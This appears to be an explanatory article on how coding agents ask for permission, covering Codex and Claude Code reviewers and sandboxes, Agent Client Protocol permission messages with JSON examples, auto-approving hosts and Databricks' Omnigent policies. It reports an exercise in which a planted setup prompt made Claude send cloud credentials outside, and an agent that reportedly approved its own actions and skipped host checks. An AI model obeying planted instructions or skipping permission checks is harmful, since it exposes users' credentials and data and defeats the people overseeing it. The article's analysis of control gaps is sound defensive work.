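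OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer that users have to turn on. The reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox or use tools with side effects, so it has fewer decisions to get wrong. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends that people who get too many routine requests first adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a writable folder. It warns against broad rules such as always allowing `python`, which would let the agent run almost anything. Claude Code suspends similar rules when a user enters auto mode, for the same reason.

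A reviewer model that compares an agent's actions with the user's request is least useful when the user has unknowingly asked for something harmful, because it is unlikely to flag an action that matches the request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A sandbox that blocks the outside address would still prevent the theft.

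The recipe database is the opposite case. Codex's sandbox lets a command delete every row without a prompt, while Claude Code's auto mode sends the same command to the reviewer, which may refuse it. A prompt could have saved the recipes if Maya had read it.

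## Permission requests when one agent runs inside another program

Maya can also run a coding agent inside her code editor instead of a terminal. The agent still decides when it needs permission, but the editor displays the dialog, and the two programs may come from different companies. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which Barbaste and colleagues credit to the editor maker Zed and to Google, turns the permission prompt into a message from the agent to the editor.

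Barbaste and colleagues found ACP in six of the eleven agents they studied. Zed, JetBrains and other editors use it to control an agent on the user's machine. Claude Code and Codex don't implement ACP, so separate adapter programs translate for them. A newer use is hosting, in which one agent product runs a rival's agent as its engine. The controlling program is called a "client" in ACP, but this section uses "host" to avoid confusion with MCP clients.

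### One request and its answer

Suppose Maya has told the agent in her editor to tidy up the recipe project, and it decides to empty the database. It reports the tool call to the editor with a title, a kind such as `delete` or `execute`, and the status `pending`. Then it asks for permission. Under version 2 of the protocol, the request could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
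  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "sess_recipes",
    "title": "Delete all recipes?",
    "subject": {
      "type": "command",
      "command": "sqlite3 recipes.db 'DELETE FROM recipes'",
      "cwd": "/home/maya/recipes"
    },
    "options": [
      { "optionId": "yes", "name": "Allow once", "kind": "allow_once" },
      { "optionId": "no", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once" }
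    ]
  }
}
```

The editor shows Maya the question, the command and two buttons. She clicks "Reject", and the editor replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "result": { "outcome": { "outcome": "selected", "optionId": "no" } }
}
```

If Maya had clicked "Allow once", the agent would have run the command itself. Under version 2 of Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, approving a request never makes the editor run anything. The editor therefore can't check that the agent runs the command the user approved, or that it obeys a refusal.

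Version 1 gave the host a little more control. An agent could ask the host to write files or open terminals, and the host could refuse. In version 2 the terminals belong to the agent, and the host only displays their output. But version 2 puts the command in its own field. A version 1 request could identify the tool call by its ID alone, so the host might have to look up the details in earlier messages about that call.

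### What the specification requires of the host

The Agent Client Protocol gives both the agent and the host program, which it calls the client, a lot of freedom over permission requests. In version 1, *Tool Calls* states that "The Agent MAY request permission from the user before executing a tool call" and that "Clients MAY automatically allow or reject permission requests according to the user settings". Version 2 keeps the sentence about clients word for word.

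| Step | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Report a tool call to the host | Agent | SHOULD |
| Ask for permission first | Agent | MAY |
| Answer without showing the user, according to the user's settings | Host | MAY |
| Answer "cancelled" if the user stops the work | Host | MUST |
| Treat an answer it doesn't understand as approval | Agent | MUST NOT (version 2) |

Agent Client Protocol's *Interface RequestPermissionRequest*, from the manual for an official code library, says the host "should present the options to the user and return their decision". This sounds stricter than the specification, but the "should" is lower-case, and the specification's MAY allows the host to do the opposite.

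An MCP server can't detect when a client skips its own approval prompt. In ACP, by contrast, the agent's permission request needs a reply. If an editor's developers never wrote the code to reply, the tool call stays pending and they see a stuck agent the first time they test it. However, an editor that approves everything automatically sends the same reply as it would if a user clicked "Allow once", so the agent continues its work and can't detect that nobody read the request.

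The last rule in the table guards against the fault that Codex's hooks had with `ask`. If a future version of ACP adds a new kind of answer, an agent that doesn't recognise it has to assume the user did not agree.

In Agent Client Protocol, a permission request must offer at least one option, but that option doesn't have to be a refusal. In the specification's example of a request to run a test suite, the only button is "Allow once". The user could still close the dialog, and the host would then answer "cancelled" under the protocol.

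### Agents that never ask

All of this depends on the agent sending a request. In *Proposal*, a GitHub discussion about ACP, a contributor argued that agents should be required to ask permission before writing files or running commands, at least where credentials or system files are involved. The contributor had read version 0.9.0 of the Python library and found that it wrote files and opened terminals without requesting permission or restricting the path. An agent that also uses MCP tools may be acting on a web page or database row that an attacker wrote, so the missing permission check could let the attacker run commands on the user's computer.

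Someone who appears to be a maintainer replied that permission "is the responsibility of each agent". Agents have their own permission settings, and people who automate their work would be frustrated if they had to approve every action.

Even if every agent asked for permission every time, a user who wanted no interruptions could have the host say yes, because hosts may already answer automatically. The better argument for leaving the decision to the agent is that the agent already makes much of the judgement. Claude Code has permission rules and a reviewing model that clear most actions without a prompt, and a host would have to rebuild something similar to avoid flooding the user with requests.

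Another participant suggested a compromise in which the agent wouldn't have to ask a person but would have to attach a permission decision to each risky action. The host could then distinguish an action that a policy had allowed from one that no policy covered. At present, a host can see that a tool call of kind `delete` ran without a permission request, but it can't tell whether the user had approved such calls in the agent's own settings.

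At least one agent apparently skipped permission requests. jflam reported on GitHub that Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, approved file writes and shell commands internally when it ran under ACP, so hosts could not apply their own rules. This is a single user's report, and GitHub may have fixed the behaviour since. It still shows that a host's developer can detect the omission, although the behaviour did not violate the specification as worded.

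### Hosts that answer for the user

Rivet's agentOS, which runs agents in virtual machines, has one of the most permissive defaults a host could have. According to Rivet's *Approvals*, a developer chooses one of three policies when opening a session and can't change it afterwards:

- `allow_all`, the default, approves every request.
- `ask` records the request and waits for an answer from the developer's program.
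- `reject_all` refuses every request, and reports an error if the agent offered no way to refuse.

The default policy, `allow_all`, applies whether or not a user is present. Suppose a developer writes a program to show permission requests to a user but forgets to set the policy to `ask`. Rivet warns that under `allow_all` no request event is sent or stored, so the dialog never appears. The agent finishes its tasks, and the developer may conclude that it never needed permission.

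Approving every permission request is defensible when an agent runs unattended in a virtual machine, and the policy doesn't widen the machine's access to files or the network. Failing to record the requests is harder to defend, because a log entry wouldn't interrupt anybody. Without one, the owner of a deleted database can't tell from the event history that the agent asked for permission first.

`allow_all` picks "allow once" over "allow always" when the agent offers both. This is the better choice because an agent that receives "allow always" may store the answer and stop sending requests, so the host can't refuse later actions. This matters more for a host with a selective policy than for one that approves everything.

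OpenHands is the more important host, because it can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own agent. A component called `ACPAgent` passes each step to the rival program. OpenHands has elaborate checks for its own agent. It prompts the model to rate the risk of each action, while other analysers look for fixed patterns, such as downloading a script and running it. OpenHands can combine the ratings by taking the highest one, in which case it counts a broken analyser as a high risk.

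Much of this may not carry over when OpenHands runs another agent. Claude Code has its own prompt and tools, so its model presumably doesn't supply the risk rating that OpenHands asks for. OpenHands could still run its pattern checks on a command if Claude Code sent it in a permission request. Barbaste and colleagues describe `ACPAgent` but don't explain how OpenHands answers such requests, with or without a user present, and they give no defaults for Zed or JetBrains. ACP support in these products therefore isn't evidence that they show permission requests to anyone.

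### One policy for many agents

Databricks built Omnigent to control other companies' agents from above. Released as open source in June 2026, it has 23 adapters, for products including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi. A company can write a policy once and apply it to all of them. Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, describe policies that also remember what has happened in a session, so the same action can be acceptable early on and need approval later. A risk policy could work like this:

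```
start of session:     risk = 0
agent searches web:   risk = risk + 10, allow
agent sends email:    if risk >= 10, ask the user
                      otherwise, allow
```

Maya's agent can send emails without her approval until it searches the web. After that, it may have read a planted instruction, so she has to approve each email. This interrupts her less often than a prompt for every email, provided someone has chosen sensible scores.

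Another policy stores the user's original request and checks every tool call against it. If Maya asked for changes to a slide presentation, the agent can't use GitHub.

According to heise online's *Meta-Harness for AI Agents*, these policies apply consistently across all the connected agents. That is true of the policy itself, but Omnigent has to enforce it through whatever each vendor provides. Barbaste and colleagues list hooks for Claude Code, Cursor and Hermes, and ACP permission requests for other agents. Each route has its own gaps:

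| Route | What Omnigent can do | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Check a call before it runs | Actions for which the vendor's product fires no hook |
| ACP permission request | Answer the agent's question | Actions the agent never asks about |

Omnigent can't easily close these gaps from outside. For instance, its hook in Claude Code would by default still miss files that Maya mentions with `@`.

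Asking the user is also difficult when a vendor's hooks ignore `ask`, as Cursor's did in January. Omnigent could get around this by keeping the hook waiting while it asks Maya in its own interface, then returning a yes or no. Zaharia and colleagues write that Omnigent's server intercepts the tool calls, which fits that design, but they don't describe the exchange with each vendor. Zaharia and Uhlenhuth write in *Introducing Omnigent* that users can reach every session from a phone, so Maya could presumably answer after leaving her desk.

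Barbaste and colleagues conclude from reading the code that Omnigent's policies fail closed, meaning that an action should stop if the policy breaks. But when the script that contacts Omnigent can't start, what happens depends on the vendor's product, and Claude Code goes ahead with the call by default. A company that relies on policies failing closed would do well to disconnect the Omnigent server and see what each agent does.

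Databricks tests part of this. Omnigent's conformance tests include a probe for policy denial, alongside checks of ordinary functions such as streaming and interrupting a task. The probe can expose an adapter that passes along a refusal which the agent then ignores, a fault that might never show up in normal work. By July, however, live tests covered only four of the main adapters. For the rest, Omnigent relied on what their developers had declared, on a best-effort basis. Barbaste and colleagues list no probe for `ask`.

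Databricks supports only Omnigent's built-in policies in the hosted version, so a company that wants to write its own policies has to run the open-source program.

### A second sandbox

A policy evaluates a command by what it appears to do, so Omnigent also needs a sandbox for commands that do something else. Databricks built one for Linux, macOS and Windows, using much the same operating-system features as Codex does. A proxy blocks network traffic to any destination that isn't on an approved list.

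The proxy can also keep passwords and access tokens away from the agent. Suppose Maya's agent needs to fetch code from a private repository. The agent has only a placeholder inside the sandbox, and the proxy replaces it with the real token when the agent sends a request to the approved address. A malicious script that copied the agent's settings would get only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. Codex has a similar mechanism, but Omnigent makes it available to the other agents it wraps.

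Omnigent runs Claude Code, whose own sandbox is optional, inside this sandbox, but it relies on Codex's built-in sandbox when running Codex. Barbaste and colleagues take this as evidence that isolation is hard to turn into a shared service. One argument for the exception is that a sandbox may not start inside another, as OpenAI found with containers. Still, a company that wants the same limits on both agents has to make sure that two different sandboxes enforce them, and a change OpenAI makes to Codex's sandbox could alter the limits only for staff who use Codex.

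Omnigent adds the most protection to agents that have few safety features of their own. Pi has no permission prompts, and Databricks says its policies can now allow Pi's tool calls, refuse them or ask the user about them. Omnigent can also run Claude Code in a sandbox, which the user might never have turned on, and it can set a spending limit for any agent. But each vendor still decides which actions trigger a hook or a permission request, and whether its agent follows the answer.
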